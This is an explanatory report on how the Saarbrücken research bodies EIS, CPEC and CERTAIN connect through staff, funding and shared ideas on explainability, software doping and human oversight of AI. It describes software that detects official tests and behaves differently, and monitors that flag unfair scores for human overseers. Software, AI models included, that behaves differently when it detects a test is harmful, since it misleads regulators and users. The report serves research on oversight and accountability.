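# How the Explainable Intelligent Systems project connects to perspicuous computing and trusted AI research in Saarbrücken

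## What are EIS, CPEC and CERTAIN?

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) and the Center for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN) share a base in Saarbrücken, Germany. All three deal with software whose behaviour people struggle to understand. From 2019 to 2024, EIS brought together philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists to study what explanations of artificial intelligence are good for. CPEC, a much larger research centre shared between Saarbrücken and Dresden, develops software that can explain its own behaviour. CERTAIN is part of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and works on guarantees that AI systems will perform as intended.

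EIS, CPEC and CERTAIN are separate bodies with different funders. The Volkswagen Foundation funded EIS. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of university research, funds CPEC. The EU's regional development fund and Saarland's economics ministry fund CERTAIN. A small group of researchers in Saarbrücken connects the three. Holger Hermanns, a professor of computer science at Saarland University, was one of the six applicants for EIS and was CPEC's spokesperson until the end of 2024. Kevin Baum, a philosopher and computer scientist, worked on EIS and then left for DFKI. In a staff profile that stayed online at Saarland University, he said he remained an associate member of CPEC while heading CERTAIN.

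A system is explainable if someone can make its workings or outputs understandable to a given person in a given context. For example, an engineer hunting a fault in a loan-scoring program needs a different explanation from an applicant whom the program turned down. In ordinary English, "perspicuous" describes a clear statement or someone who can express an idea clearly. CPEC extends the word to machines that can give an understandable account of their own behaviour, whether or not they use AI. Engineers have to build this ability into the system, whereas an explainable system may depend on an outside tool or a human expert for its explanations.

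### Explainable Intelligent Systems

EIS grew out of "Ethics for Nerds", a lecture course that Hermanns, Baum and the philosopher Sarah Sterz had developed and that Saarland University first offered in 2016. In *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, the university's press release on the project's main grant, Baum recalled that many of the things society asks of AI had seemed, in the course, to depend on people being able to understand it. He said this raised the questions of how far that connection holds and why, and whether the methods of explainable AI, the branch of computer science that produces explanations of AI outputs, can deliver what people expect of them.

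According to its website, the Explainable Intelligent Systems project asked how explainability helps to fulfil "societal desiderata" such as responsible decision-making and trustworthy AI. These desiderata are people's interests, expectations and demands regarding a system. The team expected the answer to vary from case to case, because the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it and when. Its main goal was therefore to develop a context-sensitive framework for explainability that scientists, politicians and other stakeholders could use to guide research and policy.

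Lena Kästner, then a junior professor of philosophy at Saarland University, led the project. Four of the other five applicants also worked there: Ulla Wessels in philosophy, Georg Borges in law, Markus Langer in psychology and Hermanns in computer science. The sixth applicant, Eva Schmidt, was a junior professor of philosophy at TU Dortmund. Half of the applicants were philosophers and only one was a computer scientist, which is unusual for a project about AI systems. Baum and Sterz were not applicants. The project's website lists the University of Bayreuth as a third site, although the university's press release had named only Saarbrücken and Dortmund.

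The Volkswagen Foundation (VolkswagenStiftung) first funded EIS with a planning grant of 149,900 euros, which ran from 1 April to 31 December 2019 according to *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*, an entry in the foundation's project database. Its full grant ran from 1 May 2021 to 31 May 2024.

Saarland University announced the full grant as around 1.5 million euros over three years, but VolkswagenStiftung's *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*, the foundation's separate database entry for that grant, lists 1,859,990 euros. The money came from a funding initiative on AI and the society of tomorrow. TU Dortmund's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions* puts the total for that round at about 12 million euros for eight research alliances. That averages 1.5 million each, so the university's number may have been just a round figure from the time of the announcement. The database figure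 is safer to use because it is exact and its entry marks the project as finished.

Sources also differ slightly on the start date. Saarland University dated the planning grant from February 2019 in its press release, while Hermanns's research group gave March in the university's *EIS*. The funding formally started on 1 April, the date given by the foundation.

In autumn 2019, the Saarbrücken researchers in EIS held a conference with a public panel discussion in the city hall. A workshop series, "Issues in Explainable AI", followed, with partners at Cambridge, Delft and Hannover. According to the university's press release, EIS also cooperated closely with CPEC.

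### Center for Perspicuous Computing

CPEC is the short name of Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems". Collaborative research centres are one of the DFG's large funding formats. A university applies on behalf of a group of linked projects, and the DFG funds them for a limited period, after which the centre must win an extension. The DFG calls a centre a Transregio when several universities apply together. CPEC's applicants are Saarland University and TU Dresden. The DFG's public record of the centre, *TRR 248*, also lists TU Wien, the information security institute CISPA and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems as participants.

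CPEC started in January 2019 to address a problem with how engineers build software. Programs increasingly take part in decisions that affect people, but they have no built-in way to give reasons for their results. CPEC's researchers want to change this during a system's design, while it runs, and when somebody inspects it after a malfunction or to improve it.

Their approach has two steps. First, formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for analysing a program or a model of it, produce an "explication", a precise structure that captures why the system behaves as it does. Few people could read such a structure, so specialists in visualisation, language processing and human-computer interaction then turn it into an "explanation" that a human can follow.

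This work can have practical uses and need not involve AI. Early on, the researchers built an app that lets drivers look inside their car's software and, for instance, read a diesel engine's exhaust values in real time. *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount*, Saarland Informatics Campus' announcement of the centre's second funding period, lists the app among the results so far.

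For that period CPEC arranged its fourteen research projects in three groups, which CPEC's *Research* describes:

- **Analyse & Explicate** has three projects. Classical verification checks whether a system meets its specification and returns a verdict. This group wants the analysis to bring out causes and effects as well.
- **Construct** has five projects on building perspicuous systems in the first place. One develops programming languages and tools for software that acts on the physical world, and another deals with neural networks that must choose actions in real time.
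- **Explain & Interact** has six projects, and here psychology and law join the computer scientists. Its topics include the handover of control between humans and machines in cars and aircraft, and what a drone control centre should show its staff. Project E7, "Perspicuity and Societal Risk", connects the centre to law and ethics.

EIS and CPEC drew on the same four disciplines, but in very different proportions. CPEC describes its focus as "predominantly computational", and its list of projects supports that description.

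CPEC is also much larger than EIS. Its homepage lists about 80 researchers, 50 of them doctoral students. The DFG granted it around 13 million euros for its second funding period, which runs through 2026, with about eight million for Saarland and five million for Dresden. Its funding for both periods comes to almost 25 million euros, roughly thirteen times the full grant for EIS.

The DFG has approved a third funding period for CPEC. TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026), published on 26 November 2026, puts the funding at around 13 million euros for 2027 to 2030, which would bring the total to about 38 million. The DFG (2026) reported the same day that it was extending twenty collaborative research centres, six of them Transregios. This will be CPEC's last period, because the DFG funds such centres for at most twelve years.

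TU Dresden now puts the number of researchers at around a hundred and lists DFKI, CERTAIN's parent institute, among the members. The DFG's record, which still shows the projects of the second period, does not list DFKI as a participating institution. Raimund Dachselt, a computer scientist at TU Dresden, became spokesperson in January 2025, though many older pages name Hermanns.

### Center for European Research in Trusted AI

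DFKI opened CERTAIN on 19 September 2023 with an event at Saarland University. CERTAIN describes itself on its website as a consortium of partners that is legally part of DFKI, whereas EIS is a fixed-term project and CPEC is a university research centre. New partners can join CERTAIN, and a 2024 version of its website listed Saarland University, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the French research institute IRT SystemX among its partners. The start-up money comes through a DFKI project called ToCERTAIN, which is funded by the European Union and the Saarland ministry, according to DFKI's *ToCertain*.

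CERTAIN studies trusted AI, by which DFKI means AI with guarantees about how it functions. In its launch announcement, *CERTAIN*, DFKI set the goal of systems that perform exactly as their designers intended, within ethical and functional standards, and stressed the need for certificates or seals of quality. Philipp Slusallek, the computer scientist who became CERTAIN's founding director, put the technical side first: "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics." EIS had instead started with what society may reasonably want from such systems.

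What would a guarantee look like in practice? For the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, DFKI sorted CERTAIN's methods into four strategies and chose a demonstration for each, which DFKI's *CERTAIN* sets out:

| Strategy | What it involves | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees by design | Developers build in safety and fairness features that others can verify | A checker screens training data before use |
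| Guarantees by tools | Systematic tests measure reliability and robustness | Tests check whether a generative system's outputs are admissible |
| Guarantees by insight | Simulations and visualisations open up critical decisions | Explanation methods show how a model reached its result |
| Guarantees by interaction | Human feedback improves the system | A user changes parameters and gets a new prediction |

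"Guarantee" is used broadly here. A proof that a system can never enter a dangerous state is a guarantee in the strict sense, whereas a picture of how a model reached a decision helps a person judge that decision but does not guarantee anything about the next one. Guarantees by insight are of this second kind, and are therefore the strategy closest to what EIS studied.

The other half of the aim is certification, and CERTAIN's account of it has shifted somewhat. In a June 2025 press release, CERTAIN (2025) played down labels and argued that developers should design trustworthiness in from the start, supported by testing and certification procedures. But *Who we are*, CERTAIN's current account of its mission, still includes defining "AI trust labels", alongside setting certification requirements with industry and standards bodies. The press release also announced a training programme on the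 EU's AI Act and listed law, ethics, governance and standardisation among the consortium's fields, along with computer science. The core team is small, with sixteen people listed on the website, in addition to three advisers.

Slusallek was the founding director. Baum came in shortly after the launch and took over the management on 1 December 2023, according to DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre*. A year later, the consortium's website still listed Baum as head, with Christian Müller as co-head. An executive board has since replaced that arrangement, and CERTAIN now names no single head. The board consists of Baum, Joshua Berger, Sabine Feld, Müller and Simon Ostermann. Slusallek sits on the advisory board with Kristian Kersting and Verena Wolf.

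Slusallek's present role is less clear than Baum's. DFKI's *2nd Trusted AI Day sends a strong signal for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, published after a CERTAIN conference in February 2026, calls Slusallek the centre's "scientific director", but CERTAIN's own list of people does not use that title. Baum gave the progress report at the conference, and the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 profile, *Dr Kevin Baum*, also describes Baum as a member of the executive board. The title "Head of CERTAIN" was therefore correct for Baum in 2024 but is now out of date.

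The CERTAIN consortium in Saarbrücken shares its name with a separate EU project on standards for ethical AI. Fachhochschule St. Pölten's *Standards für ethische KI in Europa setzen* (2025) is about the EU project.

### Timeline

CPEC and EIS began within about three months of each other in 2019, so neither could have been based on the other's results. CERTAIN opened more than four years later, when the full grant for EIS had about eight months left. EIS could therefore have influenced CERTAIN, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

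| Date | Body | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CPEC | First funding period begins |
| April 2019 | EIS | Planning grant begins |
| December 2019 | EIS | Planning grant ends |
| May 2021 | EIS | Full grant begins |
| November 2022 | CPEC | DFG approves the second period, through 2026 |
| September 2023 | CERTAIN | DFKI opens the centre, with Slusallek as founding director |
| December 2023 | CERTAIN | Baum becomes head |
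| May 2024 | EIS | Full grant ends |
| January 2025 | CPEC | Dachselt succeeds Hermanns as spokesperson |
| November 2026 | CPEC | DFG approves the third and last period, 2027 to 2030 |

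## Who worked in more than one of them, and who paid for the joint work?

Kevin Baum is the only person with a known role in all three bodies. Hermanns and Markus Langer, the psychologist among the EIS applicants, held posts in EIS and CPEC. Most of the EIS team had no listed post in the other two.

The table covers only formal roles, and a dash means no post is listed. Some people with a single post still wrote papers that two or three of the bodies helped fund.

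| Person | EIS | CPEC | DFKI, including CERTAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Baum | Associated researcher | Associate member; member of Project E7 | Deputy head of a research department from January 2023; head of CERTAIN from December 2023, now on its executive board |
| Holger Hermanns | Principal investigator | Spokesperson until the end of 2024, then vice spokesperson; co-leads three projects | – (contact for E7) |
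| Markus Langer | Principal investigator | Co-leads one project | – |
| Sarah Sterz | Associated researcher | – | – |
| Timo Speith | Postdoctoral researcher | – | – |
| Lena Kästner | Project lead | – | – |
| Eva Schmidt, Ulla Wessels, Georg Borges | Principal investigators | – | – |
| Anne Lauber-Rönsberg | – | Co-leads E7 | – |
| Antonio Krüger | – | Co-leads two projects | Chief executive of DFKI |

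### Shared staff

According to TU Dresden, Hermanns stayed on as CPEC's vice spokesperson after Dachselt took over. He also co-leads E7 and two more conventional computer science projects at CPEC.

In Hermanns and Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*, Hermanns says he had been investigating perspicuity since around 2016. This led to two main activities, CPEC and research on explainability with psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. He does not mention EIS by name, but the reference for the explainability research is a 2021 paper whose eight authors all belonged to the EIS team. On this account, EIS and CPEC both grew out of the same interest, rather than one growing out of the other.

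Baum's 2024 CV, *Kevin Baum, M.Sc., M.A*, lists two posts at Saarland University that ended in December 2022. One was in Hermanns's computer science group and the other at the chair of practical philosophy, where Wessels is a professor. He was therefore working for two of the six EIS applicants. The CV dates his work in EIS from 2018, before the first grant began, so he was probably counting time spent preparing the application.

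In January 2023, Kevin Baum became deputy head of DFKI's department for neuro-mechanistic modelling, which builds existing knowledge of how things work into neural networks. He wrote on his personal homepage that alongside his DFKI work he was pursuing questions about explainability and oversight, mainly through CPEC and EIS. From December 2023 until EIS ended in May 2024, he was head of CERTAIN while still associated with CPEC and EIS. In 2024 he received his doctorate in philosophy from TU Dortmund, where Schmidt is a professor.

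EIS may have helped bring Baum to DFKI, but he also had an older connection there. In 2019 he had published a paper, unrelated to EIS, on computer science lessons in primary schools with Verena Wolf, who leads DFKI's modelling department. His move is good evidence that someone from EIS helped to run CERTAIN, but weak evidence that DFKI wanted EIS's ideas in particular. He did continue working on his subject at DFKI. According to In-Mind's author profile, *Kevin Baum*, he leads a research group there on responsible AI and machine ethics, and his topics include explainable AI and human oversight.

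Langer holds a more substantial post in CPEC than Baum does. Langer and the computer scientist Isabel Valera co-lead a project on why AI systems that learn from data act as they do. CPEC placed the project in its "Analyse & Explicate" group, alongside work on verification and formal logic. Langer had moved to the University of Freiburg by 2024, which is probably why CPEC names Freiburg as a source of outside experts. Only two of CPEC's 21 project leaders, Hermanns and Langer, also belonged to EIS.

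Sterz and Speith are harder to place because they had the same mixed training as Baum. EIS listed all three under both philosophy and computer science. Sterz has been in Hermanns's group since July 2019, according to a Saarland University profile that mentions no post at CPEC or DFKI, but was first author of a 2024 paper that all three bodies helped to fund. *Dr. Timo Speith* lists a doctorate from Saarland University and a lectureship in Bayreuth, but no post at CPEC or DFKI. Speith's link to CPEC is through joint papers.

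### Who did not overlap

Explainable Intelligent Systems lists 21 people under *Our team*, not counting student assistants. Of these, only Baum is also on CERTAIN's current list of people.

Four of the six EIS applicants (Kästner, Schmidt, Wessels and Borges), including the philosophers who led EIS, lead no current CPEC project and led none of the five that CPEC closed after its first funding period. They may have had smaller roles, since CPEC names only its project leaders. The overlap between EIS and CPEC came from computer science and psychology, and from a few younger researchers with degrees in both philosophy and computer science.

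EIS and CPEC also had separate legal teams. Borges and the other three EIS lawyers worked at Saarland University's Institute of Legal Informatics, which he directs. CPEC's legal expertise came from Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden.

Antonio Krüger, the DFKI chief executive, co-leads two CPEC projects. This link between CPEC and DFKI does not depend on Baum's change of jobs and has no visible connection to EIS. One of the projects uses formal logic to represent knowledge about a system and its surroundings, and the other studies how a machine can safely take over control from a human.

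### Project E7

Project E7 is the only formal link between CPEC and CERTAIN, because both list it as one of their projects. It began in 2023, while EIS was still running. Hermanns and Lauber-Rönsberg lead it, and CPEC's *E7* lists Baum as a member affiliated with DFKI. EIS has no formal role in E7 and is connected to it only through Hermanns and Baum.

Researchers in E7 study how people should design, regulate and use software so that a human can oversee it effectively and reduce its risks. They cover both oversight while a system is running and inspections afterwards. In the interview with Steffen, Hermanns gave the example of a university that uses AI to screen applicants and appoints a trained person to oversee it. The example raises the questions of what the system should tell that person, how they can influence it, and when they are responsible for a wrong decision. The lawyers explain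 how the law deals with such cases, and the computer scientists try to turn that into technical requirements. The project is meant to produce guidelines for the rest of CPEC and to help future policymakers.

CPEC says that E7 adds law and psychology to its research. CERTAIN's *Perspicuity and Societal Risk* describes the project in very similar terms but says that it adds law and ethics, and lists Baum and Hermanns as contacts. The funder's record, DFG's *Perspicuity and Societal Risk*, supports CPEC's version because it classifies the project under psychology, private law and theoretical computer science and does not mention philosophy.

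CERTAIN's wording may reflect what Baum, an ethicist, contributes. The wording also fits CPEC's list of participants fairly well, because the list does not include Langer, who supplied the psychology in several joint papers. The difference matters for tracing the influence of EIS. Officially, the DFG did not fund E7 as an ethics project.

The people behind E7 had also worked together before it started. Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns published the workshop paper *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* in September 2021, and all of them except Lauber-Rönsberg were on the EIS team. E7 therefore funded and formalized a collaboration that was at least a year old.

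### Who paid for the joint papers

The grants acknowledged in three papers from 2018 to 2024 show how the group's funding changed.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith presented the earliest of the joint papers, *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), at a workshop in April 2018, before either EIS or CPEC had begun. They credit Hermanns's European Research Council grant (POWVER) and German excellence funding for computer science in Saarbrücken, but neither EIS nor CPEC. All three later worked in EIS, so part of its team was already studying explainability before the Volkswagen Foundation funded that work.

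*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) examines what different groups of people want from explanations of AI. It credits both projects, listing the DFG grant for CPEC, POWVER, and seven grant numbers from the Volkswagen Foundation. All its authors were on the EIS team, so the credit to CPEC does not mean that a separate group of CPEC researchers took part. CPEC was most likely credited because Hermanns, a co-author, was its spokesperson at the time.

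*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges DFG funding through CPEC, Volkswagen Foundation funding through EIS, and CERTAIN's start-up money, listed under "(To)CERTAIN".

This paper had a more mixed team, with seven authors:

- Sterz, Hermanns and Sebastian Biewer were in Hermanns's group in Saarbrücken.
- Baum was at DFKI.
- Lauber-Rönsberg and Philip Meinel were at TU Dresden.
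- Langer was at the University of Freiburg.

Four of the seven authors had been on the EIS team. Baum was the only author from DFKI, so funding from CERTAIN probably paid for his share of the work.

Six of the seven Volkswagen grant numbers in the 2021 paper are consecutive, which may mean that each of the six EIS applicants had one. The 2024 oversight paper lists only three of those six numbers. If each applicant did have one, only half of their grants supported the 2024 paper, which fits the absence of Kästner, Schmidt and Borges from its author list.

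A funding credit is good evidence that a grant paid for some of the work, most often a researcher's salary. It doesn't show how much the grant paid or which part of the paper it supported. Sterz and colleagues describe their work as only "partially funded" by the three sources. A credit also doesn't show that EIS, CPEC and CERTAIN planned the research together, because a researcher with two employers or two grants will often credit both, even if the two bodies never discussed the paper.

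A paper can also draw on earlier work without crediting the grant that paid for it. Funding lines are therefore much better evidence of shared staff and money than of influence.

### Other papers and conferences

At least two more papers from 2024, *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* and *Taming the AI Monster*, have nearly the same authors as the oversight paper. Baum, Sterz, Hermanns, Langer and Lauber-Rönsberg co-wrote both. Much of the joint output therefore comes from a few people who repeatedly wrote together.

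A few collaborations went beyond that circle. Sterz and Langer published in 2024 with Anna Maria Feit, who co-leads a different CPEC project. Hanwei Zhang, a computer scientist in EIS, wrote *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2025) with Sterz, Hermanns and the Dresden lawyers. That paper had no DFKI author, so EIS and CPEC people also worked together without CERTAIN.

Another 2025 paper, on how people judge whether an AI system is trustworthy, has Baum, Sterz and Langer among its six authors. A preprint had already appeared in 2022, when EIS was still running and Baum had not yet moved to DFKI.

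The researchers also met at AISoLA, a conference on AI and formal methods that first took place in Crete in October 2023. Baum, Langer, Schmidt, Speith, the philosopher Thorsten Helfer and the lawyer Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil wrote the introduction to its track on the ethics and social effects of AI. All six came from EIS, although Baum was already working at DFKI. At the same conference, Baum, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and others gave a talk on human oversight under the EU's proposed AI Act. The talk looks like a forerunner of the 2024 paper.

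More than a year after the EIS grant ended, the same six people and a new co-author, Sophie Kerstan, wrote the introduction to the "Responsible and Trusted AI" track for the 2025 conference. Schmidt was among them despite having no listed post at CPEC or DFKI.

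## Which ideas did the three share?

EIS, CPEC and CERTAIN most clearly share the idea that people who must answer for a system's decisions need to understand it well enough to step in. The researchers arrived at this idea through work on dishonest software, robot ethics and explanations. Some of that work predates all three bodies.

### Software doping

Software doping is the practice of hiding a function in a program that favours one party against the interests of the user or society. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) gives examples such as printers that refuse another manufacturer's ink and phones that speed up when they detect a performance test. In the best-known case, Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted heavily unless the software detected the official test set-up. Hermanns co-wrote the 2018 paper, and the same definition already appears in *Is your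 software on dope?* (2017), so the idea predates both EIS and CPEC.

Defining a clean program is harder. The definition by Barthe and colleagues covers both standard inputs and inputs near them. For standard inputs, it could require a printer to work the same way with every compatible cartridge, as long as the documents meet an agreed standard. The diesel software would pass if this were the only requirement, because the only standard input was the official driving test, and the exhaust was fine on that test. For nearby inputs, if a driver departs from the official test by a "reasonable distance", the emissions may also change only by a reasonable amount. A contract has to specify both distances.

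In Hermanns and Steffen's interview, Hermanns also uses the diesel affair to explain why CPEC's research extends beyond AI. He calls it a prime example, a software scandal with no AI in it. He says that some seven years after the affair came to light, court cases were still partly about working out what the software did.

### A robot whose principles explain its choices

Baum and colleagues also cite the diesel scandal in their 2018 framework to show that investigators need explanations to tell deliberate misconduct from a malfunction.

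Their own example is a hospital robot with a limited battery and up to three patients. The robot must repeatedly choose between answering a request and recharging. Patients do not tell it how urgent a request is, because they might exaggerate, so the robot has to work with probabilities.

A robot that only maximised expected benefit could leave a dying patient and go to recharge because several emergencies were likely later. Baum and colleagues think people would not trust such a robot. They propose using a ranked set of moral principles to remove forbidden options before the robot looks for the most efficient of those left. They call this step a "deontic filter"; in philosophy, "deontic" means "concerning what one ought to do".

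The filter works only if the robot knows all the relevant facts. For the more realistic case in which it doesn't, Baum and colleagues proposed a graph of arguments. Each argument combines a possible situation (the patient needs resuscitation), a principle that would apply, and the options that the principle permits. An argument counts for more if the situation is likely and the principle is important. The robot stores the graph, which contains the reasons for its choice, so making the decision also produces an explanation. They did not settle how to turn the graph into something a nurse could follow. CPEC later took up that kind of translation as a separate research task.

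### What explanations are supposed to achieve

The 2021 EIS model starts from the people who receive an explanation. Langer and colleagues break the path from a technical method to a useful result into three links, which a tool that scores university applicants can illustrate:

1. An explainability approach provides information. For example, a program lists the grades and test results that lowered an applicant's score.
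2. The information helps someone to understand the system. An admissions officer now sees what the score depends on.
3. That understanding affects whether the system meets people's desiderata, such as the officer's wish to catch unfair scores.

Context influences the second and third links. The same list might help an experienced officer but confuse an applicant, and even an officer who understands it gains little without the time to act on it. If an explanation fails to help, researchers can use the model to look for the fault in three places.

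Langer and colleagues argue that all the other benefits of explanation come through understanding. They distinguish five groups with different desiderata: users, developers, deployers, regulators and people affected by a system's decisions. This is the most distinctive contribution from EIS because it defines what an explanation must do to count as good.

The team also searched the literature and found more than 100 publications that presented explainability as essential for meeting such desiderata. Most only asserted the benefit. For example, the review lists 67 publications that linked explanations to appropriate trust without testing the link, and 11 that tested it. Of these, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. None of the 13 publications listed under trustworthiness had tested their claims.

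### Explainability and perspicuity

The 2021 workshop paper *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* brought CPEC's central term to requirements engineering, the part of software development that defines what a system must do.

In Baum and Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum*, Baum calls explainability one of several "perspicuity properties". Another is transparency, which gives outsiders access to such things as the training data and the system's role in a decision. A university could be transparent about its admissions tool in this sense and still be unable to say why one applicant scored badly. On this account, EIS studied one of the perspicuity properties. Baum also distinguishes explaining an output from justifying it, since a good explanation may reveal that the output was wrong.

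### Human oversight of an admissions tool

All three bodies helped to fund research on human oversight that combined work on software doping with work on explanations. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023; journal publication 2024), Biewer, Baum and colleagues began with cars. They recorded ordinary trips, used the data to predict emissions, and searched for driving patterns close to the official test that would produce far more pollution.

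For a 2020 Audi A6, the researchers found a driving pattern with predicted nitrogen oxide emissions of 182 milligrams per kilometre, compared with an estimated 86 on the official test. For the 2021 model, the worst prediction was 11, compared with 9. They had not yet driven these patterns in a real car, so the result for the 2020 model gives investigators a lead but does not prove doping.

They then applied the same idea to people. Just as cars that drive in nearly the same way should pollute about equally, applicants with nearly the same record should get about the same score. The rule is d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′)), where P is the scoring program, i is a real applicant and i′ is an invented one. The difference between their scores, d_out, may not exceed a limit, f, that depends on the difference between the applicants, d_in.

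In the paper's invented example, an employee called Unica oversees a program that scores applicants for a doctoral programme on their last university's ranking, their grades and a test. She rejects those below a threshold unless she finds a fault in the score. A monitoring program searches for invented applicants who break the rule, and flags three of 4,096 real ones:

- **Alexa** has a low score and faces rejection. Her invented counterpart, who differs only in having attended the university ranked just below hers, scores much higher. Unica discovers that mainly people of colour attend Alexa's university, which suggests racial discrimination.
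- **John** has an average score, but his counterpart scores much lower. Unica looks at his record, which includes a test result of 13%, and rejects him.
- **Eugene** has a top score and his counterpart an average one. He would have gone through either way, so nothing changes.

The monitor can prove that a score breaks the rule but not that a score is fair, because the search may miss a counterexample. It also needs sensible measures of how similar two people are, and the authors call choosing them an open problem. They describe the whole case as a toy example.

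### Four conditions for effective oversight

A warning from the monitor is of little use if Unica cannot act on it. In their 2024 paper, Sterz and colleagues define oversight as effective if the person in charge meets four conditions. They compare these conditions with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the version Parliament had approved, which was not yet law.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Closest match in Article 14 |
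|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | The ability to override an output or stop the system |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output correctly |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The ability to decide against using the system; awareness of automation bias |
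| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risks | Almost none |

Unica has causal power if she can overrule a score and report the fault to the tool's provider, but not if the university ignores her objections by default. The monitor improves her epistemic access, but she also needs some knowledge of society to understand what Alexa's case may mean.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate the need for self-control with someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles and whose mind wanders because nothing happens. Unica could have the same trouble with 4,093 applicants who raise no alarm. Intentions matter too, because a racist in her job could deliberately mark down people of colour whom the program had ranked highly. Such a person might meet the first three conditions and still make the outcome worse.

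According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make an overseer morally responsible. Their formula is therefore "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Explanations matter here because without some insight into the scores, Unica could not fairly take the blame for them. Hermanns says in his interview that oversight appeals partly because it gives responsibility back to a human, so that familiar legal tools such as insurance and compensation work again. By the paper's standard, that is fair only if the human meets the conditions.

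Sterz and colleagues find Article 14 uneven. It mentions a specific feature, a stop button, alongside a vague duty to enable understanding. It singles out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking, though tiredness and other biases matter too. It also omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand as much as its outputs. Providers now have longer to work this out because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

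The authors admit that the four conditions are abstract and do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough in a given job. They also say that researchers still need to test how factors such as training or time pressure affect each condition.

A more basic doubt is whether people can oversee these systems at all. Sterz and colleagues report that overseers sometimes trust a system too much and miss its errors, or trust it too little and overrule correct outputs. Training and confidence scores have not helped consistently. In some studies, however, operators did catch a machine's mistakes, and in certain tasks people decided more accurately when they chose from a short list that a program had prepared.

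Explanations may not make oversight effective either. In Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil*, the EIS lawyer recalls a conference talk on an experiment in which explanations changed how often users overruled a system but did not make their decisions more accurate. Some users rejected correct advice because its explanation was weak. In the EIS model's terms, the explanations affected behaviour but did not satisfy the relevant desideratum, more accurate decisions. The four conditions are therefore best read as a checklist for designing and testing oversight, not as evidence that it works.

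### From explanations to trust and certification

One line of work at DFKI moves from explaining a system to judging whether it deserves trust. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of how people form an impression of a system's actual trustworthiness. If that impression is accurate, they can sensibly decide when to rely on the system and when to reject its output. The idea is older than Baum's move to DFKI.

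Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so they depend on others to do it. Baum says in his interview that certificates, seals and the reliability of the institutions behind them shape trust in AI. Biewer and colleagues had made a related suggestion, that regulators and watchdogs could use their fairness analysis to check a system under controlled conditions, in effect auditing it.

CERTAIN's plans for certification and trust labels fit this line of thought. But many other organizations also want to certify AI, so this is weak evidence that the plans came from EIS.

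### From giving reasons to acting on them

The other line of research at DFKI concerns moral reasons. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Susanne Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued that people who act on an AI system's recommendation need an explanation of it to be responsible for the decision. They thought explanations in terms of reasons were especially suitable.

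Two years later, DFKI researchers tried to make reasons part of how a machine chooses. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz et al., 2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In its example, a simulated agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The agent has a reason to wait if someone is standing on the bridge, and a reason to attempt a rescue if someone is drowning.

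Sometimes the agent cannot do both. At first it does not rank the two reasons and picks one at random. Suppose it waits and the person drowns. A "moral judge", who may be a human or another program, then tells the agent it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds this reason to its rules if it is missing, and ranks it above the reason it had followed. In similar situations later, a filter blocks every action incompatible with the rescue.

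The bridge paper credits the term "deontic filter" to Baum, Hermanns and Speith, so this link back to 2018 is documented. The main change is that the agent can now learn its principles from criticism. The connection to the 2022 article is looser. The bridge paper does not cite it, but it does cite a book by Mantel on acting for reasons. The paper included no evaluation and did not yet deal with judges who contradict themselves.

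*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) developed the approach further by adding a rule-based judge to the training process to simulate the feedback. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other AI agents, including those that run on language models.

GRACE has three parts. A moral module determines which kinds of action are permissible, a decision module picks the most effective action among them, and a guard blocks anything that breaks the rules. The paper's example is an AI therapist that must keep a patient's secrets but may have to disclose them if the patient is in danger. A human adviser can correct the system by naming the right action and the reason for it. Jahn and colleagues mention two trial implementations, one with reinforcement learning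 and one with language models, and leave a fuller empirical evaluation for future work.

GRACE also connects the two DFKI lines of research. The paper cites Schlicker and colleagues to argue that separating moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals makes a system easier to oversee and therefore more trustworthy. It presents GRACE as a contribution to research on AI with safety guarantees, which is CERTAIN's declared subject.

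### Should people trust AI?

Hermanns and Baum differ on trust. Hermanns considers it too subjective to be a good target and would focus on trustworthiness instead. He points to psychological studies in which people trusted a system less once they understood it. If so, a company that wanted people to trust its system more would have a motive to explain it less.

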